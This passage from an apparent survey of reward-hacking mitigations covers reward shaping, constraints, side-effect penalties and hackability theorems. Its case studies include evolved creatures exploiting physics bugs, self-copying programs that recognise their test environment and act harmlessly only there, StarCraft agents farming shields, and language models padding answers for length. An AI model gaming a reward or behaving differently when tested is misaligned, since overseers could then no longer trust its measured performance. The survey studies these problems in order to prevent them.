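Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward with this guarantee, if the designer assumes nothing further about the environment. Other kinds can still work in particular environments. But a penalty for distance from the goal, for example, may discourage a route that first leads away from the goal to reach a door, a problem *IncentRL* (2026) raises.

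The same proof shows why potential-based shaping can't repair a wrong reward. Shaping preserves the ranking of policies, so if the unshaped reward ranks an exploit first, the shaped reward does too. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt. In the table, the prompt has a potential of 3 and there is no discount, so each answer loses 3 points and B still scores one point higher. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different estimates of how much each action will earn. The agent then corrects those estimates using the original, unshaped rewards.

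Potential-based shaping is useful against exploits of the shaping reward. A designer of the CoastRunners boat race could have rewarded finishing and used progress along the course as a potential. Circling in the lagoon would then have earned nothing from the shaping. A poor choice of potential can still slow learning and waste exploration (Brown University lecture slides, 2024), but it doesn't change the best policy.

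### Hard constraints and Lagrange multipliers

With a constraint, the designer sets a limit and leaves the training algorithm to find the penalty that enforces it. In the example, the aim is to maximize the average P while keeping the average length at or below 150 tokens. The algorithm does this by maximizing

P − λ(n − 150),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty rate that changes during training. It rises while the average length is above the limit and falls while it is below, but never goes under zero. The table shows the scores when λ is 0.02.

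λ starts at zero and rises because B is too long. Once λ passes 0.005, A scores higher than B. A is well under the limit, so λ falls and settles around 0.005, where A and B score the same. The best policy under this constraint writes A three times out of four and B otherwise, which averages exactly 150 tokens. A limit on an average permits an exploit some of the time, and the agent has an incentive to use the whole allowance. A designer who wants no padded answers at all has to limit each answer separately.

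*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests such a patch in a small environment. A robot on a grid of 25 cells can carry each of four pieces of dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. An agent trained on the proxy reward alone covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none.

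Osei had built the exploit in, so the patch could target it exactly. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each piece of dirt it covers, and another if it is still carrying dirt when time runs out. Every piece that disappears from the sensor's view is then either delivered or counted as a cost, which gives an exact identity for the totals over an episode:

gain in proxy reward = true reward + cost.

If a designer caps the cost at K, the true reward can never fall more than K below the gain in the proxy. Osei proved this but didn't train an agent under a hard cap. The experiment used a fixed multiplier of 2, so it tested an ordinary penalty.

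The patched agent stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. It must have picked up another piece and never delivered it, because its total cost was 1 with nothing covered. This contradicts Osei's statement that the agent also stopped abandoning dirt.

Besides receiving the penalty, the agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the demonstrations gradually dropped out of the agent's memory, and its performance then fell back toward that of the unpatched agent. As in *RLVP*, the penalty made the exploit unprofitable, but the agent needed examples to find the longer honest route. The identity also means anyone who can measure the cost can calculate the true reward by subtraction. Few designers can observe an exploit completely enough to do this, and Osei tested only one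 arrangement of dirt and bin.

### Penalties for side effects nobody has listed

Designers use side-effect penalties to cover exploits they haven't named. These penalize any change to the environment relative to some baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) identifies three bad incentives that such penalties can create, depending on the baseline and the measure of change.

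Interference occurs when the baseline is the environment's starting state. People and natural processes also change the environment, and the agent can reduce its penalty by stopping them. For example, it might prevent a person from eating lunch because eating it would change the environment.

Comparing the environment with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves that problem but creates an incentive for offsetting. Suppose a robot's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. After collecting its reward for the rescue, the robot can avoid the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

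Magnitude insensitivity comes from a crude measure of change. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent could still restore the starting state, breaking one vase incurs the full penalty and breaking ten more adds nothing to it.

The proposed patch compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on the latest step. The rescued vase is then part of the baseline on every later step, and putting it back earns nothing. The penalty is proportional to the average, over all states x, of

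max(0, R(baseline, x) − R(current, x)),

where R measures how easily the agent can reach x. Each broken vase puts more states out of reach, so each one adds to the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) later adopted the same stepwise baseline, partly because it doesn't charge an agent repeatedly for one action.

This design avoided all three incentives in preliminary experiments. The environments had to be small because the method calculated reachability between every pair of states and ran a simulator to find the baseline. Doing nothing can also cause harm. A car whose driver does nothing will probably crash, so an agent that causes the same crash incurs no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline for driving, but the designer would then have to define a suitable baseline for each task.

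### Two limits on any fixed reward

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict definition of when a proxy is safe to optimize without restriction, which can be applied to a proxy that combines these patches. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. They are unhackable if no such pair exists, even if one function treats two policies as equal and the other does not.

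Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen forms an unhackable pair with the true reward, as long as the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

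Coarse values can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the true values. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for cleaning each of three rooms, and their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. Cleaning the first two rooms is better than cleaning only the third under both rewards. If the third room's true value is 3 instead, the proxy still gives a higher reward for cleaning the first two, even though their true values add up to only 2.5.

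The safe proxies stop being safe once the robot can act at random. With the proxy that omits the kitchen, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else averages 0.5 on both, so it scores higher on the proxy despite earning less true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this always happens. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. One way to show this is to suppose that the pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant, then take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. A policy that picks between these two at random can match any value in between. For any third policy, one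 such mixture equals it in true reward and one equals it in proxy reward. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the third policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for each policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies alike.

A patch that removes one wrong ranking can't make a proxy completely safe while other wrong rankings remain. This is true even if we ignore policies that earn little proxy reward, or consider only policies that are nearly deterministic. For any finite set of policies, however, there is a useful proxy that is unhackable on that set without matching the true reward exactly.

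The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It also defines hackable very broadly. A pair counts as hackable if some elaborate behavior has a high true reward and a low proxy reward, even though training on the proxy would hardly ever find that behavior. Skalse and colleagues say that this is arguably too strict a standard, and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. They conclude that designers have to restrict the available policies or limit optimization.

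*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what a designer would worry about. It counts a proxy as hackable only if the policy that is best under the proxy has a lower true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. An imperfect proxy may therefore not count as hackable, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict.

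The second limit concerns what the proxy leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person values, all of which draw on limited resources, and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce it further to improve an attribute in the proxy.

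One of their examples is a service that recommends content. The person values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement begin at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total value of 16. If the robot optimizes a proxy made up of revenue and engagement, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes equal 5. If the robot continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement each reach about 7.1 and the total falls to 14.1, below where it started, even though the proxy has risen throughout.

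The loss is limited here because no attribute can fall below zero. Under the main theorem, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually makes the person worse off than any chosen level, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, as happens when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources. It doesn't apply to a robot that stops early.

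Penalizing one more attribute adds it to the proxy, but the theorem still applies to the attributes left out. This is one way a patch can cause reward bias substitution, the transfer of optimization from one feature to another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss disappears if the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, which is roughly the aim of a side-effect penalty.

They also consider a person who updates the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot can destroy resources, even a short run may do more harm than good, and only switching it off at once is safe in the worst case. If the robot never wastes resources, the person can guarantee improvement by choosing the attributes that matter most at each update. This works as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates and the most important attributes still differ in how much they matter.

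## Patches against size and physics exploits in simulated bodies and games

Designers of simulated creatures and game-playing agents have updated their proxies between runs since at least the 1990s, usually because an exploit had already appeared. Most of their accounts contain few numbers, but several describe what the optimization produced after the first patch and how the work ended.

### Bodies that exploited their size

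In Karl Sims's 1994 simulations, evolution shaped both the creatures' bodies, which were made of connected blocks, and the small networks that drove their joints. Each creature was scored on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount that Sims hoped for limbs or snakelike movement, but the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them farther.

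A rigid tower that topples moves its center of gravity sideways by about half its height. A tower 10 meters tall would average roughly half a meter per second just by falling, and one twice as tall would score twice as much. Sims responded by adding a settling period at the start of each simulation. Towers then fell before scoring began, which used up the stored energy that had been the only advantage of height. Krcah's new score for jumping creatures, by contrast, still favored tall bodies.

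Other creatures that Sims evolved exploited errors in the simulator. It calculated motion in small time steps, and errors could build up when a body part moved fast. Some swimming creatures gained speed from these errors by twitching small parts of their bodies. Creatures bred for jumping threw themselves into the air by knocking two of their own corners together. After these bugs were patched, evolution produced many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics. The two exploits came from separate tasks, so they didn't arise as replacements for falling over.

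Small bodies can also exploit simulator errors. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells. The long steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision, and the force that pushed the cells back out made the creatures vibrate and drift along. The researchers responded with three changes at once: a larger minimum body size, more damping on contact with the ground and an adjusted time-step calculation. The first change restricted the body, while the other two addressed the simulator error that small bodies had exploited.

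Some designers restrict bodies before evolution starts. *Increasing Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures with the ESP Method* (Lessin, Fussell and colleagues, 2015) describes how Lipson and Pollack evolved walking robots for 3-D printing. Lipson and Pollack required each robot to keep its center of gravity above its supports at all times, because they expected real motion to differ from simulated motion. The rule was meant to make the evolved designs transfer reliably to real robots, and it would also have excluded Sims's toppling towers. However, it rules out running and jumping, because a body doing either is off balance for part of every stride.

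Growing a larger body is sometimes a legitimate solution rather than an exploit. Lessin and colleagues took creatures that could already walk and evolved them to reach for a high target. With a fixed skeleton, a snakelike creature's best score in ten runs was 0.174. When evolution could also change the skeleton, the creature grew an extra segment and scored 0.267. The researchers wanted a high reach, so the longer body served the true reward. Because a body shaped for reaching might no longer walk, they had decided in advance to give a score of zero to any mutant whose walking got worse by more than a preset amount. The longer creature still walked acceptably.

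### Patches that led to another exploit

Charles Ofria studied populations of small computer programs that copy themselves. A program that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied itself sooner. Ofria wanted to know how these programs adapt to frequent harmful mutations. He expected gains in copying speed to obscure the answer, so he added a filter in advance. After every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

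Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. These mutants looked harmless in the test but copied themselves quickly outside it.

Ofria's first patch gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but rates kept rising because organisms began to perform the rewarded tasks at random. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of skipping it during the test. The filter tested organisms only when they mutated, so one lucky result probably protected an organism's descendants until their next mutation.

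The second patch succeeded. As the experiment ran, Ofria tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Organisms no longer faced a separate test that they could recognize or pass by luck.

William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. They scored each arrangement with the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point in space, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model to rule this out. The next run again produced excellent scores, this time by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

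The model was presumably accurate for the arrangements physicists had tested it on, but evolution searched the untested ones. Forbidding one impossible arrangement did not correct the scores of the others. Nobody knows how many more rounds of patching the project would have needed.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2020), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40 percent of each 240-step game, the seekers couldn't move and neither team earned any reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

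Early versions of the playground had no boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, hiders picked up a movable wall and ran away behind it forever, so they always won. The technology site Packt Hub describes the same exploit with a box and says it happened only rarely. Depending on which account is right, the patch fixed either a problem that decided every game or one that seldom occurred.

The researchers responded by enclosing the play area in walls. They also gave agents −10 for going too far outside an 18-meter square, which Dharna and colleagues take to be a backup in case agents got past the walls. If so, the penalty was partly a patch against an anticipated exploit. It presumably applied at every step an agent spent outside, since a hiding team could earn up to 144 points in a game and a single deduction of 10 wouldn't have removed the incentive to run away.

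The agents stopped fleeing and developed the kind of play the researchers had wanted. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and after 10 million more, the hiders learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected the agents' strategies to stop developing there.

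At 380 million games, however, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, which they could do even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box and gripping it could push itself and the box along together. A designer who stopped watching after three times as many games as the first four stages took would have missed this exploit.

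Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at an angle that forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. If these were the walls the researchers had added to prevent fleeing, that patch made the ramp exploit possible, but box riding did not depend on the walls.

Baker and colleagues left box riding in the published experiment and counted it as the fifth of six strategies, although Dharna and colleagues class it as an exploit of the simulator. The hiders partly countered it by locking the boxes before building a shelter, but their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Competition made the exploit harder to use, whereas correcting the simulator would have removed it.

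### Shield farming and leaving the area in StarCraft

In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), each learning agent controls one soldier in a small battle against the game's built-in AI. The benchmark offers two rewards. The simple one is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The default is a shaped reward for damage, kills and winning.

The shaped reward encouraged agents to let enemy shields recover and then shoot them down again. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lighter version of the benchmark, explains that every health or shield point removed from an enemy counts toward the reward. The total is scaled and meant to stay between 0 and 20, but regeneration can push it higher. Before scaling, the standard bonus is 10 points for a kill and 200 for a win. If an enemy's shields hold 50 points, shooting them down five more times adds 250 points, more than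 the bonus for winning. Agents could in principle collect these points first and win afterward, but a battle that reaches the time limit counts as a defeat.

Dharna and colleagues write that this exploit was patched, but it still worked in 2021. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested a new training algorithm on the benchmark's 14 battles. In one, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, faced five Zealots, which fight at close range. The Stalkers soon won almost every time, but as training continued, their reward rose sharply while their win rate fell and became unstable. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to keep the enemy alive and repeatedly damage its shields for reward.

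A reward that subtracted every point the enemy regained would have removed most of the incentive, because each round of recovery and damage would have added up to about zero. The code's maintainers apparently didn't settle on a fix. *GitHub / oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests*, an undated list from Ecosyste.ms, shows a bug report about the reward function still open after more than three years. Also open is a proposed change, "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal", whose title suggests that the code could reward agents even while the enemy's shields recovered.

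There was a good reason not to patch the reward, since a patch would have made new scores hard to compare with old ones. Samvelyan and colleagues ask researchers to use the default reward and not to alter the environment for this reason. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the standard reward for damage, kills and wins. The exploit does limited harm because researchers judge agents by their win rate, which exposes farming when it makes agents lose.

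A later benchmark, *JaxMARL* (2023), apparently unintentionally removed the opportunity by giving units in its StarCraft-like game extra health instead of shields. The stated reason was that shields need ten seconds out of combat to recharge and would seldom do so in such a short battle. That is probably true of most battles, but the Stalkers have to run from the Zealots for at least 100 steps to win, which leaves time for shields to recover.

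In the other StarCraft exploit, agents ran out of the area in which the learning system controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought competently, so the reward went up. The researchers discovered this when they looked at the agents' behavior, then changed the boundary rules so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

The agents' escape from the area probably came before shield farming, and under a different reward. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's designers, places the escape in the first experiments, which used no reward shaping, while shield farming depends on a shaped reward for damage. Dharna and colleagues present shield farming first, although Foerster is their own source. There is therefore no good evidence that the patch for shield farming drove the agents out of the area, or that a patch for the escape led to shield farming.

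### Changing the measure or the environment

The table counts rounds of patching after the first exploit. Every patch counted was reactive, except for the probable backup in hide-and-seek. The count excludes Ofria's original filter, which was planned in advance.

| Case | What the designers changed | Rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's walking creatures | When scoring starts | 1 | Falling earned nothing |
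| Soft robots | Simulator and minimum size | 1 | No later exploit on record |
| Ofria's organisms | Test inputs, then the rule for removal | 2 | Copying rates stopped rising |
| Carbon structures | Energy model | 1 | Another physical error; project ended |
| Hide-and-seek | Walls and penalty | 1 | Fleeing stopped; physics exploits followed |
| StarCraft, leaving the area | Boundary rules | 1 | Built-in AI no longer took over |
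| StarCraft, shield farming | Unclear | Unclear | Exploit still worked in 2021 |
| *Pokemon Red* | Novelty threshold | 1 | Agent explored the map |

A change to the environment can make an exploit impossible, so the designer doesn't have to work out how large a penalty would deter it. Changing the environment may also be the only sensible option when the reward is right. In the StarCraft escape, the agents' side did win battles. The problem was who fought those battles, which a better measure of victory would not have revealed.

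Some environment patches are very simple. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were meant to learn which objects were edible, but the program always alternated food and poison. Networks with almost no connections did well by reversing their last choice, whatever the object was. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem. In the video game NERO, a bug in the game engine let evolved robots wiggle up vertical walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

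However, each of these repairs fixes only one fault, and a physics simulator may contain many. A repair also changes the conditions for every other behavior. In hide-and-seek, for example, the walls may have given hiders somewhere to push the ramps.

Changing how a reward is measured leaves the exploit possible but stops rewarding it. Whidden's *Pokemon Red* agent kept an index of shrunken screen images. At each step, the program searched the index for a close match, and if it found none, it gave a reward and added the new screen. This got the agent out of its starting room quickly, but animated scenery later trapped it because the changing images kept counting as new. Raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be left the scenery in the game but removed the reward for watching it. A threshold set too high would also have withheld the reward for a new place that looked like an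 old one.

Lessin and colleagues changed a measure in a more elaborate way. Their creature had to attack a harmless target and flee from a dangerous one, approaching from several directions. Without extra terms in the score, evolution settled on one fixed response for each direction, whichever target was there. The researchers therefore took the higher and the lower of the creature's two scores in each direction and averaged each over all n directions. With f⁺ as the average of the higher scores and f⁻ as the average of the lower ones, the total was

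(f⁺ + 2n·f⁻) / (2n + 1).

Suppose there are four directions, and a creature that always attacks scores 1 on every harmless target and 0 on every dangerous one. A plain average would give it 0.5, but this formula gives it only 1/9 (about 0.11). A creature that always responds correctly gets 1. The small weight on f⁺ still rewards a first step toward either skill. Evolution did produce a creature that distinguished the targets.

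Neither approach was clearly more reliable. The successful patches mostly removed whatever made the exploit score well, such as the energy in a falling tower or the predictable order of the food. The carbon patch removed one instance of a fault that the model also had elsewhere.

### Why these cases give no success rate

Six of the eight rows in the table, counting hide-and-seek, record a patch that stopped the exploit it targeted, but 75 percent would be a meaningless success rate. Lehman and colleagues used digital evolution mailing lists to ask researchers for stories, and published 32 of them. Such a collection misses both patches that worked at once and exploits that nobody noticed. These omissions bias the rate in opposite directions by unknown amounts.

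How a project ends also affects the count. Designers generally keep patching until something works, so the last patch in a finished project is usually a success. Ofria's sequence contains one unsuccessful filter, one partial improvement and one success, but a short retelling might mention only the success. Abandoned projects, like the physicists', are probably less likely to be published. The number of rounds also depends on how a round is defined. The soft-robot researchers made three changes together, and there is no way to tell which of them mattered.

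A patch can also look successful because training stopped too early. The StarCraft agents won almost every battle before they began to farm shields. Recalling these cases from memory adds further errors, as the conflicting accounts of the StarCraft benchmark and of the fleeing hiders show.

Researchers have the impression that exploits are common. OpenAI, announcing the hide-and-seek results, wrote that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways. Lehman and colleagues think a gap between the intended goal and the actual score is probably the most common source of surprise in their field. Neither statement indicates how often patches work.

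Removing a working patch can show what it prevents. Simulated humanoids usually train under a rule that ends the trial when the torso drops below a certain height. The rule saves computing time and makes learning more stable, and it also prevents a robot from earning reward by moving along the ground. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Batra and colleagues removed the rule while searching for gaits with every possible amount of foot contact. The robot fell over at once and learned to push itself forward with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground. The algorithm was designed to look for unusual gaits, so ordinary training for speed might not have found this one. Repeating the test with ordinary training in many environments, removing one safeguard at a time, would let designers compare results with and without each safeguard,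 which anecdotes don't allow.

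## Patches against length in training from human preferences

When developers train a language model on human preferences, its answers usually get longer, often without getting better. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, call this the most common form of reward hacking in practice. Researchers noticed it in some of the first models trained this way, so the patches described here mostly draw on experience from earlier runs. A long answer isn't always an exploit, since it sometimes contains more of what the person needed.

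### Why reward models favor long answers

The bias starts in the preference data, where it can be slight. In Anthropic's widely used set of chatbot dialogues, preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, according to Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer answer in a pair was preferred 55.7 percent of the time in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6 percent in Stack, where forum users voted on answers to technical questions. The figure was 63.1 percent in RLCD, a set of dialogues with automatically generated preferences.

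Reward models exaggerate this tendency. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 for a reward model trained on WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a reward model judged each training pair. It hardly learned to tell the two answers apart in most pairs. Where it was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were pairs in which people had preferred the shorter one. These models apparently learned little else as firmly as length, which is easy to learn.

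A designer can't just remove the effect of length on the reward, because length is partly a sign of quality. A thorough explanation with evidence takes more words than a vague one, and some users ask for detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Bu and colleagues (2025) of two methods for making a reward model ignore length. Both methods more than doubled the model's failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

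Length is also tied to other features of an answer. Models may write more when they are unsure, because they add qualifications, and reward models can score a correct but hedged answer below a wrong one stated confidently. A length penalty further encourages the model to drop the qualifications. Flattery can also be short. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

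### Penalties, balanced data and a separate score for length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on the three datasets, sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide, and compared the scores within each bin. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. The figure was 27 percent for RLCD and 53 percent for Stack, where answers had little room to grow because they started close to the length limit.

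The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length,

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|,

which is highest when an answer is exactly as long as the target. Automated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT model to the starting model in 56 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent for training with the real reward model. On the other two datasets the formula did slightly better than the reward model. The judges weren't simply choosing the longer text. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model gave longer answers than the formula did, but won only 48 percent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and so pushed the model toward more descriptive writing.

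None of the patches worked on all three datasets. With a length penalty added to the reward, training failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty cut answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but judges preferred the patched model to the unpatched one only 44 percent of the time. Tripling the KL penalty nearly halved the length of WebGPT answers, with a win rate of 45 percent against the unpatched model, but did not change length on RLCD. Rescaling the reward by its running average and spread did the least harm on WebGPT, where it cut answers to 128 tokens with a win rate of 49 percent.

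They also tried balancing the preference data, discarding surplus pairs so that the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer than the rejected one only as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. This worked well on Stack, where the length correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The trained model wrote shorter answers than it had before training and won 57 percent of comparisons with the unpatched model. On WebGPT the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing, and training with it failed. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. Balancing seems to help only if the data contain another signal that the reward model can learn in place of length.

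Chen and colleagues' method, ODIN, keeps all the data and trains the reward model to give each answer two scores, whose sum has to predict which answer people preferred. Extra terms in the training loss push one score to correlate with the number of tokens and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length score and trains the language model with the other, which should reflect quality.

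On held-out preferences, the patch reduced Kendall's tau between reward and length, a measure of how closely the two rankings agree, from 0.422 to 0.008. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. But it still did worse than chance when people had preferred the shorter answer, getting 45.4 percent of those pairs right, compared with 39.3 percent without the patch.

Chen and colleagues tested whether ODIN preserved quality by training many versions of Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and comparing each method's best results at the same average length. GPT-4, the judge, scored ODIN's models higher at every length from 210 tokens up, even though the competing models also used tuned length penalties and limits on the reward. Eight college students compared answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths and also preferred ODIN's models to those trained with a length penalty. Scores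 on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

Later attempts to reproduce the method went less well. Lamparth and colleagues report that Bu and colleagues found no advantage for ODIN over an unpatched model, as it won 28 percent of comparisons and lost 31 percent. But ODIN's answers were also shorter, averaging 206 tokens against 261. Kim and colleagues (2026) got a worse model with the patch than without it, but that model was also worse than before training, so their run may simply have failed.

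An earlier method by Shen and colleagues (2023) used a small extra reward model to absorb the length bias, then discarded that model before training the policy. Human judges preferred the resulting policy to an unpatched one in 57 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half, and its answers were shorter in all six configurations tested.

### Length without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, by making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable than they are under a frozen reference model. There is still an implicit reward for each answer,

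β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model),

where β has the same role as in the KL penalty. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more probable.

Park and colleagues found that DPO also exploits length. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Its answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, even though the preferred answers were only a few tokens longer than the rejected ones.

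The patch starts from a reward that includes a penalty of α for each token. In the training formula, this adds α times the difference in length to the difference between the two implicit rewards. Suppose α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer. At the start of training both implicit rewards are zero, so ordinary DPO gives the preferred answer a 50 percent chance of winning. The patch adds 1 to the difference, which raises the chance to 73 percent. Because length now accounts for part of the preference, the model learns less from the pair. If the preferred answer is instead 100 tokens shorter, the chance is 27 percent, and the pair changes the model about 2.7 times as strongly as when the preferred answer is longer.

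Patched models wrote answers of nearly the same length as before DPO. In one comparison on the dialogues, the unpatched model's win rate peaked within the first tenth of the first pass through the data, while its answers almost doubled in length. The patched model kept improving for two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. The result is more convincing because the judge was GPT-4, which is known to favor long answers.

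The largest improvements that Park and colleagues report, close to 20 percent on dialogues and 15 percent on summaries, are less secure because they come from comparing models with the same answer length but different values of β, so the penalty isn't the only difference. Lamparth and colleagues point out that when β was 0.05 for both models, the penalty lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56 percent to about 45. They estimate that this drop was statistically significant, though Park and colleagues called it insignificant.

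Park and colleagues also checked whether the implicit reward still depended on length. On answers from the preference data it hardly did, and under a strong penalty it even favored shorter ones. But on answers written by the trained models, length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variance in the implicit reward in their main comparison. By Lamparth and colleagues' count, it explained 19 to 37 percent in 11 of the 12 penalized settings. Testing the patch only on the preference data would therefore have missed the remaining bias.

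### Correcting the evaluation for length

Language models used as judges also tend to favor long answers, so an ordinary win rate can't show whether a length patch preserved quality. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, such a judge compares a model's answers with a set of reference answers. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version, which applies the same kind of patch to the evaluation that others apply to the reward. It fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, then uses that model to estimate what the win rate would be if both sets of answers were equally long.

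Correcting for length substantially reduced the gains that models had made by being wordy, but the correction is incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23 and 29 percent when it was told to write at different lengths. A difference of a few points between two patches may therefore still come from length. The correction also leaves the judge's other preferences in place, including any for formatting or a confident tone, and it may remove some of the credit that longer answers deserve when they are better.

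### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Most earlier patches assume that each extra token raises the reward by the same amount. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead learn how the bias varies with length. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from the length of each answer alone. Finally, they train the reward model further so that it still predicts people's preferences but its scores no longer correlate with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the small network can learn whatever length bias remains.

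The fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes dips. A fixed penalty per token that is right for short answers would therefore be too large for long ones.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the reward model, accuracy rose from 56.9 to 65.7 percent on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer and fell from 80.7 to 73.6 percent where they had preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy barely changed. Zhao and colleagues then used each reward model to relabel 8,000 preference pairs and trained a language model on the new labels with DPO. The table shows the results, with win rates measured against the model before DPO. MT-Bench uses a language model to judge two-turn conversations, and IFEval tests whether answers follow precise instructions.

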